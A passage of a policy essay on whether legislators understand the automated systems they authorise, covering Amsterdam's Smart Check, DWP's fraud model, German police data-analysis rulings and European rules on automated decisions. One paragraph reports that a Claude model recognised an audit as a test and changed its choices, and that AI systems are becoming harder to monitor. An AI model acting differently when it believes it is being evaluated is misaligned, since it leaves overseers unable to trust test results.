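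Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting for one characteristic could leave people with a combination of characteristics worse off. For example, a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

The elected city council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, years after work on it began and the same month officials had planned to start the live pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the journalists that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

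Officials also listed the model in the national Algorithm Register, on a page titled *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"). According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better. These claims rest on tests from before the pilot. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, now lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims.

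#### The live pilot

The pilot ran for several months in 2023 and processed nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

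Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would follow from training data with so many suspicious cases. Officials could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women against 80 men. Random variation would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias but could not rule out a smaller one.

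The city's own account is more favourable than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' figures are more detailed, but they too depend on the city's calculations, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. According to both accounts, nobody could rule out discrimination.

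That led Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, to announce in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

If the council had voted on Smart Check just before the pilot, its members would have had better evidence than most legislatures see, and that evidence would have favoured approval. They could not have known that the bias would reverse. But they could have decided questions that IJmker called "something you cannot put into a checkbox": whether the city should profile applicants at all, which kind of fairness mattered most, and which pilot results would end the project.

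A vote against the model would also have had a downside. When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, who were biased according to the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back was a decision too.

### Why members don't know

Some facts about a system do not exist when members vote. Nobody could have told Amsterdam's councillors in early 2023 how Smart Check would treat that summer's applicants, and more study beforehand would have helped little. In such cases, members can only approve a trial and keep the power to end it.

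Many other facts are unknown only because nobody has measured them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system based on five years of real decisions, notes that such independent evaluations are still comparatively rare. A legislature can order these measurements before it votes, or make them a condition of its approval.

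Sometimes officials know the facts and don't share them, as with Robodebt's averaging. The British advances model is a more recent case. DWP began using it in May 2022, according to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. DWP had already refused many freedom of information requests about its systems. An NAO report that July was, to the Public Law Project's knowledge, the first confirmation that DWP used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud (*DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*).

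Members of Parliament learned little more when they asked. In a written answer published on Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* page, a minister refused to release the results of the trials because fraudsters could use them. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported that Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, had promised the committee publishable analyses in the next annual accounts. The Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reported that the accounts mentioned a fairness analysis and no immediate concerns, but left out the results.

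The Public Law Project used a freedom of information request to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) fairness analysis of its AI fraud detection model. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP first published detailed results itself in July 2025, three years after it started using the model.

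The financial results also took years to appear. Over three years, DWP rejected about 2,300 flagged requests a year, less than 0.2% of all requests, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The NAO put the savings at £4.4 million. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 alone, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment*. Secrecy is reasonable for the model's features, but publishing these numbers would not help anyone cheat. The model is reportedly three times as effective as manual sampling, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how common fraud is. If 2% of randomly sampled requests were fraudulent, a method three times as effective would find fraud in 6% of the requests it flagged, so 94 of every 100 people flagged would be innocent.

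Finally, members sometimes fail to use information they already have. The Council of State's warning about SyRI's false positives was in the papers when the House let the bill through. In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), which any member could read, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its requirements. Members do ask questions once journalists or auditors have raised an issue. After a news report, the D66 member Rens Raemakers asked about algorithms that predict welfare fraud, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. After Rotterdam's audit office had criticised the city's welfare model, members asked whether the model was self-learning (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

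Few members have time to read every audit, so it would be harsh to call them negligent for not doing so. But a member needs no technical training to ask what share of the people a system flags will be innocent, and it is also useful to learn that the ministry can't answer.

### General-purpose models

All of this assumes a system with one task. Public bodies now also use general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the same model can summarise a case file, translate a letter or suggest whether to refuse an application. The model has no single error rate to put before a legislature, because each task has its own. An official can also change how the model handles a task in minutes by rewriting its instructions. Members who approve "the use of AI" in an agency therefore approve tasks that nobody has thought of yet. They could instead list the permitted uses, and require the agency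 to test each one on its own cases and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Those tests may also be less reliable than they look, because some models can detect when they are being tested. In 43% of transcripts from the AI company Anthropic's automated audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An agency can reduce the problem by drawing its test cases from ordinary work and having staff recheck a random sample of them by hand. Monitoring a model in use may not make up for weak tests, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

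## What must a legislature decide for itself?

No legislature can write every rule of a computer system into a statute, and no constitution requires it to. But constitutions reserve some choices for the legislature, and since 2018 judges in several countries have had to decide which choices about software are among them.

### Where the limits come from

Germany's constitutional court developed the *Wesentlichkeitstheorie*, or essentiality doctrine, in the 1970s. Under it, parliament must itself decide whatever is essential for people's basic rights, and the more deeply a measure intrudes on those rights, the more detail the statute needs. Ministers can fill in the rest by decree, but Article 80 of the constitution requires the statute to specify the content, purpose and extent of their power.

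In 1978 the court applied the doctrine to a technology whose risks nobody could fully foresee. Opponents of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar had challenged its permit, and a lower court doubted whether the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 was specific enough to cover such a plant. The constitutional court upheld the act because parliament had made the essential choice when it decided to allow nuclear power. The judges thought that demanding a guarantee against every risk would ignore the limits of human knowledge, but added that parliament may have to reconsider if later developments cast doubt on its decision. Members can therefore validly authorise something they do not fully understand, but they have to keep monitoring it.

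Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this to require foreseeability, meaning that the rules must be accessible and clear enough for the people affected to know in what circumstances officials may act. In 1984 it ruled against the United Kingdom over phone tapping because nobody could say with reasonable certainty which parts of the practice were governed by legal rules and which were left to official discretion. The SyRI judgment also relied on Article 8, because Dutch judges cannot review statutes against the Dutch constitution.

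Rules can meet the foreseeability requirement even if the legislature did not write them. The Strasbourg court counts ministerial decrees and even judge-made law as "law". In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police could fix that by rewriting their own policy, without a vote in Parliament.

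Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a subject for the legislature. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea patrols that the Council had adopted without Parliament's full involvement. The rules gave border guards powers over people on board ships, and the judges held that granting those powers required political choices by the legislature.

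In the United States, the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from giving away its legislative power. Congress may let an agency make rules as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Congress must also be very explicit when it delegates "major questions" of great importance, as Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*. The intelligible principle test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court used it to strike down statutes only in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme against a similar challenge by six votes to three.

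### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

The most detailed ruling on automated systems concerns the German police. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state parliament created a specific legal basis for it only in 2018, in section 25a of the police act, which let police link and analyse stored personal data to avert a danger or, at an earlier stage, as a precaution against serious crimes. Hamburg adopted nearly the same text in 2019 but had not used it by the time of the ruling.

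The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes the police platform in Hesse, to which 2,099 people had access. Police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them precautionary. It automatically imported data from the case management system, which holds criminal complaints, notes on traffic accidents and the details of witnesses. When the judges asked how the police kept out data with no bearing on future crimes, the interior ministry replied that, from a criminological perspective, one could never rule out that a record mattered. In its view, nobody who appeared in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

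The court held that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police use. The seriousness of this interference depends mainly on which data the software may use and which methods it may apply, and a legislature can control both. It can lawfully either reserve powerful analysis for identifiable dangers to something as weighty as a person's life, or let police act earlier with a tool restricted so tightly that it intrudes much less. Hesse and Hamburg had instead let police act early with an almost unrestricted tool.

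For the second option, the court set out what parliament has to put in the statute itself:

- which datasets the platform may contain and how far it may import them automatically (if the list is not exhaustive, the statute must provide for published criteria in delegated legislation);
- a ban on using data from bugged homes and from remote searches of computers;
- an explicit ban on self-learning systems;
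- basic limits on automation, for instance on how often the software may repeat the matching process with its own results.

Officials may work out the technical details because these change often, but they must turn them into general rules, document them and publish them. The court reasoned that people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and judges get few chances to clarify a vague provision case by case. Publication is meant to make up for that, mainly by giving data protection officers something to check.

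Hamburg's parliament had tried to keep self-learning software out. It replaced the word "analysis" (*Datenanalyse*) in the draft with "interpretation" (*Datenauswertung*) to signal that the software would not evaluate anything by itself. The court found no significant difference between the two words. The same section still listed goals that would require data mining.

The states also pointed out that existing technology could not do everything the text permitted, and that the police did not intend to use it so broadly. The court rejected this argument because it assessed the powers by what they made legally possible, so neither the members' expectations nor the restraint of the police counted in the law's favour. Members who pass a broad provision with a modest system in mind have still authorised the broad version.

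The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void but let Hesse keep its own, under strict conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest. It did not rule on the power to analyse data in response to an actual danger, because the complainants had not argued that part well enough. It also left open whether a statute needs limits on data and methods when parliament sets the high threshold.

### What the German states did next

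The ruling prompted a wave of new federal and state police laws, two of which already face constitutional complaints (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Bäuerle also counts almost three dozen earlier rulings on the security authorities' information powers. In this ruling, as in those, the court required legislators to improve the text of the law rather than forbidding the instrument.

Two states that legislated in November 2025 drew very different conclusions from the judgment, according to Verfassungsblog's *Patchwork Policing* (2025). Baden-Württemberg's act excludes data from bugged homes and online searches, routinely includes case files, and allows some other sources, such as seized devices, only where an individual case requires it. Police may use the results of radio cell queries, which list the phones near a mast at a given time, only if there is a danger. The government's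 bill, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), describes the aim in terms close to Hesse's, as bringing previously separate police data together on one platform.

North Rhine-Westphalia set almost no limits on the data and lifted its earlier ban on self-learning systems. It left the essential rules to internal guidelines, which the Verfassungsblog article calls unconstitutional. That seems right for precautionary searches, where the court clearly required an explicit ban. A state could still try to defend self-learning software in cases of serious danger, because the court has not decided what the statute must contain in such cases.

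Hesse rewrote section 25a after the judgment, and in December 2024 it removed restrictions on the use of AI. A new complaint is pending, and in March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association that has long opposed police surveillance, sent the court a technical opinion, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026). It argues that two fundamentally different systems could both comply with the new text. The section names the types of police data but leaves the configuration and the supplier to determine the weights, thresholds and method of linking records. The head of the authority can also order "essential changes" to the system after hearing from the state's data protection commissioner.

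The new section excludes data from bugged homes and remote searches, rules out a direct connection to the internet, and normally limits the storage of phone traffic data to two years. It also requires methods that are reliable and largely free of error and discrimination, but doesn't define these terms. After the first judgment, Hesse's parliament became more specific about the data but remained vague about what the software does with them.

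Other critics also focus on the data. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that the police merge the records of victims and witnesses into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search, and that the laws set no time limits or threshold for storing them. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the options the court gave them for setting limits.

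Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026) criticises bills on automated data analysis by the federal police forces for leaving open how to prevent discrimination and how humans will control the analysis. In October 2026 the Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described these powers as planned. The intelligence services have been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years without specific rules from the legislature, according to the think tank interface.

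### Rules that rewrite themselves

French and EU judges dealt with self-learning software before the German court did, and in different ways. In 2018 the French parliament allowed public bodies to base a decision about an individual entirely on an algorithm. Some senators objected that a self-learning algorithm revises the rules it applies, so the administration would in effect hand its rule-making power to software.

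The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the act because it allowed only algorithms that apply rules and criteria the responsible body has fixed in advance, and because it included safeguards. The body must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and explain the algorithm's main features on request, and a human must look at the case afresh on appeal. Officials may not base a decision solely on an algorithm whose workings they have to keep secret, or on one that can revise its own rules without the responsible body checking and validating the changes.

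The judges derived the last condition, the limit on self-learning systems, from wording in the act. Members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, had proposed that wording in an amendment requiring a public body to control its algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. According to the explanatory note, this would keep officials from using deep learning systems they could no longer explain. French members thus made understanding a legal requirement for the officials who use a system, but not for themselves.

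The EU case began when a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law on airline passenger data. The Belgian constitutional court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 21 June 2022. Thönnes and Vavoula (2023), in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains*, note that the ruling already counts as a landmark. The EU directive behind the Belgian law lets authorities screen passengers against "pre-determined criteria". It doesn't mention machine learning, but the judges concluded from the word "pre-determined" that authorities may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

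The judges gave two further reasons, which resemble the EDPS's objections to ETIAS. Without an explanation, an official can't meaningfully review a match, and a passenger has little chance of challenging it in court. The judges also required the criteria to take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as those against.

The scope of this ban is unclear. A model that officials train once and then freeze has fixed weights, so it might count as "pre-determined". But if nobody can explain its results, the judges' reasons would apply to it as much as to a model that keeps learning. The German court's reasoning has the same tension, since it warned that even rigidly programmed systems can be too complex for anyone to scrutinise.

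The French rule has a larger gap, because it applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision. It doesn't cover a risk score that leads an official to open an investigation, which is how most of the welfare systems that have caused trouble worked. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it held that a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the organisation receiving it relies heavily on it. When a score counts as an automated decision, public bodies generally need a law that authorises the scoring and protects the people scored.

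### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down part of a scoring scheme with little discussion of the software. From 2014, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A computer scored their answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, those rated furthest from the labour market, were offered very little. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

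Poland's human rights commissioner took the scheme to the Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018. Article 51 of the constitution says the state can require people to disclose information about themselves only on the basis of a statute. Parliament had voted for profiling, but a minister had decided by regulation which data job centres would collect for it. The Tribunal held that the statute itself had to specify the data.

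Parliament could have copied the minister's list into the act, but it abolished profiling in 2019, after the state audit office had also criticised it. The judges had not ruled on whether the scoring was accurate or fair, but their ruling brought the scheme back to parliament when members knew how it had worked, which was probably more useful than a better drafted list.

### Finland and Austria

In Finland, which has no constitutional court, members of parliament on the Constitutional Law Committee hear legal scholars and then give an opinion on whether a bill fits the constitution. The other committees treat these opinions as binding in practice.

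Around 2018 and 2019 the committee received several bills that would have let individual authorities, such as the immigration service, make automated decisions. It was concerned about the principle that public power must rest on an act of parliament. It was also concerned about accountability, because Finnish officials are personally liable for their decisions and it was unclear who would be liable for one that no official had made. The committee called for general legislation instead of a separate clause for each authority. Meanwhile the tax administration was already issuing automated decisions in large numbers, and in 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that it lacked a sufficient legal basis for them.

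Under the general law, which took effect on 1 May 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed beforehand that the matter requires no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. People must write the processing rules in advance, based on the applicable law. This allows rule-based systems, but not learned models, to make the decision. For example, an authority could automate decisions on a flat-rate benefit that depends on age and residence, but not on whether a family needs a social worker.

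The law also requires the authority to tell people that a decision was automated and to publish its decision to start using the system. As a rule, people must be able to ask for a review by a human. But the Finnish rule, like the French one, covers decisions that conclude a case, so it does not obviously apply to a model that only selects whom to inspect.

As recently as July 2026, the government decided to supplement its bill on technology in social care to make the rules more precise, after an opinion from the committee. It announced the change in a notice, *Hallitus täydentää esitystä teknologian hyödyntämisestä sosiaalihuollon palveluissa* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026). A Finnish government can thus learn that a bill is too vague in time to change it, whereas Hesse's police had used their platform for five years before the court ruled.

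Austria took a more permissive route. On 23 September 2026 the Nationalrat, the lower house, amended the general act on administrative procedure to create a legal basis for chatbots that help people file applications, for fully automated decisions, and for "no-stop" procedures, in which an authority grants a benefit without any application. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a release by the parliament's press service, summarises the debate.

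The governing parties presented the change as support for officials. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, said that clear limits would apply to automated decisions and that authorities would have to label them. He expected such decisions for things like fee notices and general subsidies. Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat, explained that anyone can object within two weeks, in which case the automated decision lapses and a human makes a new one.

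Opposition critics wanted parliament to decide more. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens complained that each authority, not parliament, would decide where to automate, and that the act did not settle who is responsible for mistakes. Markus Tschank of the far-right FPÖ called the act a stockpiled authorisation for AI decisions without clear limits. Veit Dengler, an independent, supported automation but wanted the law to treat generative AI separately, because he thought parliament had not yet examined it closely enough.

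Zorba's first complaint applies to Finland too, where each authority also judges in advance which matters are simple enough. But Finnish authorities may use only systems whose rules people have written, whereas the Austrian opposition's main worry was that Austria's act set no such limit. The right to object protects people by giving them a human decision without a court case, but it helps only those who notice within two weeks that something is wrong.

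### Can a formula satisfy Congress's duty?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that a US agency's reliance on machine learning generally does not violate the nondelegation doctrine. They note that the doctrine's intelligible principle test requires little, since courts have accepted statutes that tell an agency to act in the "public interest". A learned model, by contrast, needs an objective function, a formula for what it should maximise or minimise. Its designers must state the goal with mathematical precision, so the software has a far more exact instruction than most agencies get from Congress.

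Coglianese and Lehr also consider the stricter case law on delegating power to private parties, where courts worry that a company will pursue its own interests. An algorithm has no interests of its own, and they compare it to a measuring instrument. Officials choose the goal, decide how to use the result, and can switch the system off.

The earlier example of 100,000 claimants shows what such a formula contains. Suppose the agency minimises a total cost in which one missed fraudster counts *w* times as much as one innocent person flagged. The costs of the low and the higher threshold are then

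400*w* + 9,800 and 800*w* + 4,900.

The two thresholds are equally good when *w* is 12.25, and the lower one is better only if the agency considers a missed fraudster worse than that. The formula makes the value judgement explicit, as Coglianese and Lehr argue, and shows it more clearly than a phrase like "increased risk".

But in practice an agency would choose *w*, and the nondelegation doctrine concerns Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation by narrowing its own power. Under that rule, a delegation's validity depends on whether the statute contains an intelligible principle, however precise the agency's formula is. The German court took much the same view of the restraint shown by Hesse's police. Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that machine learning adds no new constitutional defect,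 mostly because the intelligible principle test is so easy for Congress to meet.

Another objection is that the formula can precisely specify the wrong target. Congress might tell an agency to find fraud, but the software will learn to predict what past investigators labelled as fraud, and its predictions will reflect their choices about whom to visit.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), question whether legislatures are justified in delegating at all. Legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise, and officials who hand decisions to software they can't explain are no longer using that expertise. This objection doesn't depend on the intelligible principle test, so it remains even if Coglianese and Lehr are right about the doctrine. It is weaker where officials have tested the software carefully and know when not to trust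 it.

General-purpose models make the 2017 argument harder to apply. An official who uses one to assess benefit applications writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the formula used to train the model had nothing to do with that benefit. The agency's instruction may then be no more precise than the statute.

### Clearer text or better understanding?

Hamburg's change of wording is a good test of what these rules achieve. Members of its parliament wanted to exclude self-learning software and knew enough to see the danger, but their text failed. Members who knew nothing about the subject could have met the court's requirements by copying them into a bill. The judges considered what the text permitted, not what members had read or whom they had consulted. That is understandable, because judges can compare a statute with a constitution but can hardly test what a whole parliament knew.

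Drafting a precise text can still make members learn something. To decide whether radio cell data belong on a police platform, a committee first has to find out what they are. The federal data protection commissioner told the German judges that a single query yields around 100,000 pieces of data. Members in Baden-Württemberg had a reason to ask about such data because their act regulates them separately, while members in North Rhine-Westphalia could vote without asking.

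None of these rulings requires legislators to set an acceptable error rate, or even to be told what the error rate is. The Federal Constitutional Court treated a tendency to err as one factor that makes an intrusion more serious, and mentioned that a statute may have to require monitoring of the software's performance, but it left the details open. The EU judges knew that most passenger matches were wrong and still set no maximum error rate. A statute could therefore satisfy all of these courts even if nobody who voted for it knew how many innocent people the system would flag.

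Caputo offers a reason not to expect more of legislatures. Congress often creates an agency because it does not understand a field, and American courts can't judge the substance of many agency decisions. They check instead whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record. On this view, good procedure can partly replace understanding. Procedure works less well as a substitute when the agency can't give its reasons because the software doesn't reveal them.

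For that situation, Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, places the duty to understand on the government. Ministers answer to parliament, and they can't meaningfully account for software whose workings they don't know. The duty would be hard to meet in Hesse, where Kurz and colleagues report that Palantir treats the inner workings of its system as a trade secret and sends its own staff to the police to install updates. A member of parliament who asks the interior minister how the platform links two people may get no useful answer, even if parliament has carefully listed the datasets.

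## Do technical briefings give lawmakers enough understanding?

Two randomised experiments in the United States have shown that briefings can change what legislators do. But neither experiment was about software, and neither tested whether the briefings improved legislators' understanding of the subject. What legislators can learn about a particular system depends mostly on who briefs them and whether that person has examined how it works.

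### Who briefs members, and who has seen the system

Most briefings come from the ministry that wants the power to use the system. It writes the explanatory notes, answers written questions, sends officials to committee meetings, and decides what to mention. The ministry has the best access to the system, but the officials it sends may not know it well. SyRI's project leader, for example, relied on colleagues for the technical side.

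At a hearing, a committee picks its own witnesses. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, spent fourteen months on *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It received more than 70 written submissions, held ten oral sessions with academics, campaigners, technology firms, regulators and the minister for AI, and had the law professor Karen Yeung as a special adviser. Hearings like these teach members a lot about general problems, such as people often not knowing that AI was involved in a decision about them. They are less useful for finding out how one ministry's model behaves, because outside academics have rarely seen it and the supplier wants to keep selling it.

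Many legislatures also have research services, such as the House of Commons Library in Britain and the Congressional Research Service in the United States. Members decide what to ask, but the researchers work mainly from published documents. If a ministry hasn't published a system's error rate, they can only point that out.

California has a stronger arrangement for health insurance bills. When a bill would make insurers cover a treatment, the legislature can ask the California Health Benefits Review Program, based at the University of California, to estimate the medical effects and cost before members vote. All the legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* considered independent agencies like this the most effective and feasible way to increase the use of evidence. A similar unit for automated systems could estimate how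 many innocent people a fraud model would flag, if the ministry gave it the test results.

Technology assessment bodies study how a technology may affect society. The US Congress founded one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it, and congressional committees requested most of its studies. One of these, from 1986, examined a forerunner of SyRI's technique, in which federal agencies compared computer files to find people who wrongly claimed benefits. OTA found no firm evidence on whether this paid for itself. Two years later, Congress passed a law that required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of such matching and to verify a match independently before cutting anyone's benefits. The study may not have caused the law, but it gave members a source of information about the practice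 other than the agencies' own press releases.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's own budget. Critics had also complained that OTA's reports took too long. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, now does some technology assessments.

European parliaments kept their technology assessment offices. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, writes briefings of a few pages on subjects approved by a board of mostly MPs and peers. In 2020 it published one on interpretable machine learning, meaning models whose results people can explain. The German Bundestag's office, TAB, was founded in 1990 and is run by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Bundestag committees propose its subjects, and the research committee decides. The Dutch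 Rathenau Instituut, founded in 1986, sets its own work programme, although the education ministry funds it.

A member who has read a good briefing from a legislature's technology office will know, for example, that a model can disadvantage migrants without using nationality as an input. But these offices explain kinds of technology and don't normally inspect a particular ministry's software. Audit offices do, though usually only after the software is in use.

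| Who briefs | Who chooses the subject | Access to the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The ministry | Full, though the official who briefs may not know it well |
| Witnesses at a hearing | The committee | Rare, except for officials and suppliers |
| Parliamentary researchers | The member who asks | Usually none |
| Technology assessment office | Members, or the office itself | Usually none |
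| Audit office | Mostly the auditors | A legal right to inspect, usually after launch |

### Two experiments on informing legislators

The effect of a briefing is hard to measure because legislators who ask for one tend to be interested already. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) avoided this problem by choosing at random which bills each legislator was briefed on. Zelizer, a political scientist, worked for the veterans caucus of a US state legislature that he doesn't name. The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills about veterans. Each legislator received a one-to-one briefing on four of the bills, with a short research report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer recalls holding the meetings himself.

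Zelizer measured whether legislators cosponsored a bill, which means signing it as a public supporter. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had been briefed and 8.1% of those on which they had not. After allowing for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimated that briefings raised cosponsorship by 5 percentage points, or about 60%.

One bill contained a drafting error serious enough to provoke powerful interest groups, and the briefings were critical of the bill. Of the 55 legislators who missed the briefing, 51 (93%) voted for it, compared with 16 of the 21 (76%) who attended. The gap amounts to only a few votes, and Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact. Zelizer finds the result reassuring because it suggests that legislators care whether a bill is well made. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. Some of the briefed legislators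 were apparently still reacting to the old draft, and nobody had told them about the correction.

The briefings studied in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Zelizer concludes that information can polarise a legislature because it helps members act on preferences they already had.

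Zelizer didn't test what legislators knew, so those who signed a bill might have understood it or might have just trusted the visitor from the caucus. Zelizer did check whether the briefings had merely alerted legislators to bills they would otherwise have missed. The briefings probably conveyed more than that, because their effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, where everybody would have noticed them. Still, the bills were easy to understand. One let students keep a scholarship for longer if they took military training courses.

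A sympathetic briefing raised support on average, which is a little worrying for votes on automated systems. A ministry could expect to gain votes by clearly explaining the purpose of a scoring system and leaving out its error rate. Members would be better informed than before but might still have no idea how many innocent people the system will flag.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran a larger trial in the US Congress, published in 2021 as *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. For one group, trained staff asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then matched it with a team of researchers who met the office and could supply factsheets, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The other group received only publicly available research material.

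About six months later, the first group rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues. The groups did not differ in how much they valued research for making specific decisions or for defending a position they already held. Crowley and colleagues also found that offices in the first group were 23% more likely to have introduced a child or family bill containing language about research evidence.

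These measures are weaker evidence of understanding than they may sound. The survey respondents were staff, mostly legislative assistants, who rated their agreement with statements about the value of research. A bill counted as using evidence if it cited a study or merely called for one, so an office could score well by proposing research into a question that nobody there could answer. The trial does show that an organised outside group can get busy offices to engage with researchers, which is useful to anyone who wants to set up a similar service for software.

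Legislators can also change their votes because of information that has nothing to do with how a policy works. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Members may also look for facts only after making up their minds. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) studied congressional staff and found that offices most often used scientific information to support established positions.

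### What members say they know

The Dutch House of Representatives has examined its own knowledge more openly than most parliaments. In 2019 it appointed a temporary committee to study how members could better understand and oversee digitalisation. In its May 2020 report, *Update vereist* ("update required"), the committee said that the House dealt with digital subjects piecemeal and needed more expertise. It recommended a permanent committee, and the House set up the Committee on Digital Affairs in 2021.

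The Senate has a similar problem. Juliette Ermers works for its digitalisation committee two days a week while writing a doctorate on how parliament can oversee algorithms. In myScience's *Parliament must gain control over the use of algorithms*, she says that some senators know little about digitalisation. Senators work part-time, which makes it harder to keep up, and staff try to help with expert meetings and field visits. Ermers also points out that a programmer with little legal training may translate a law into code that departs from what the legislature meant. Her account is the impression of an insider who prepares senators for votes on digital bills.

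Leiden University's *Reijer Passchier's AI research cited in Follow The Money article* quotes Passchier, a constitutional lawyer, as saying that "citizens, courts and parliament often don't understand how government systems work". Local councils seem to have the same problem. In the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority cites surveys in which council members doubted that they knew enough about AI, and adds that only a few local audit offices examine AI systems.

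American surveys from the past two years mostly cover use and opinion:

- Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that six in ten US policymakers use AI at least once a day, most often for background research.
- Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) described a poll in which most respondents used AI for their legislative work. Forty of Ohio's 132 legislators replied.
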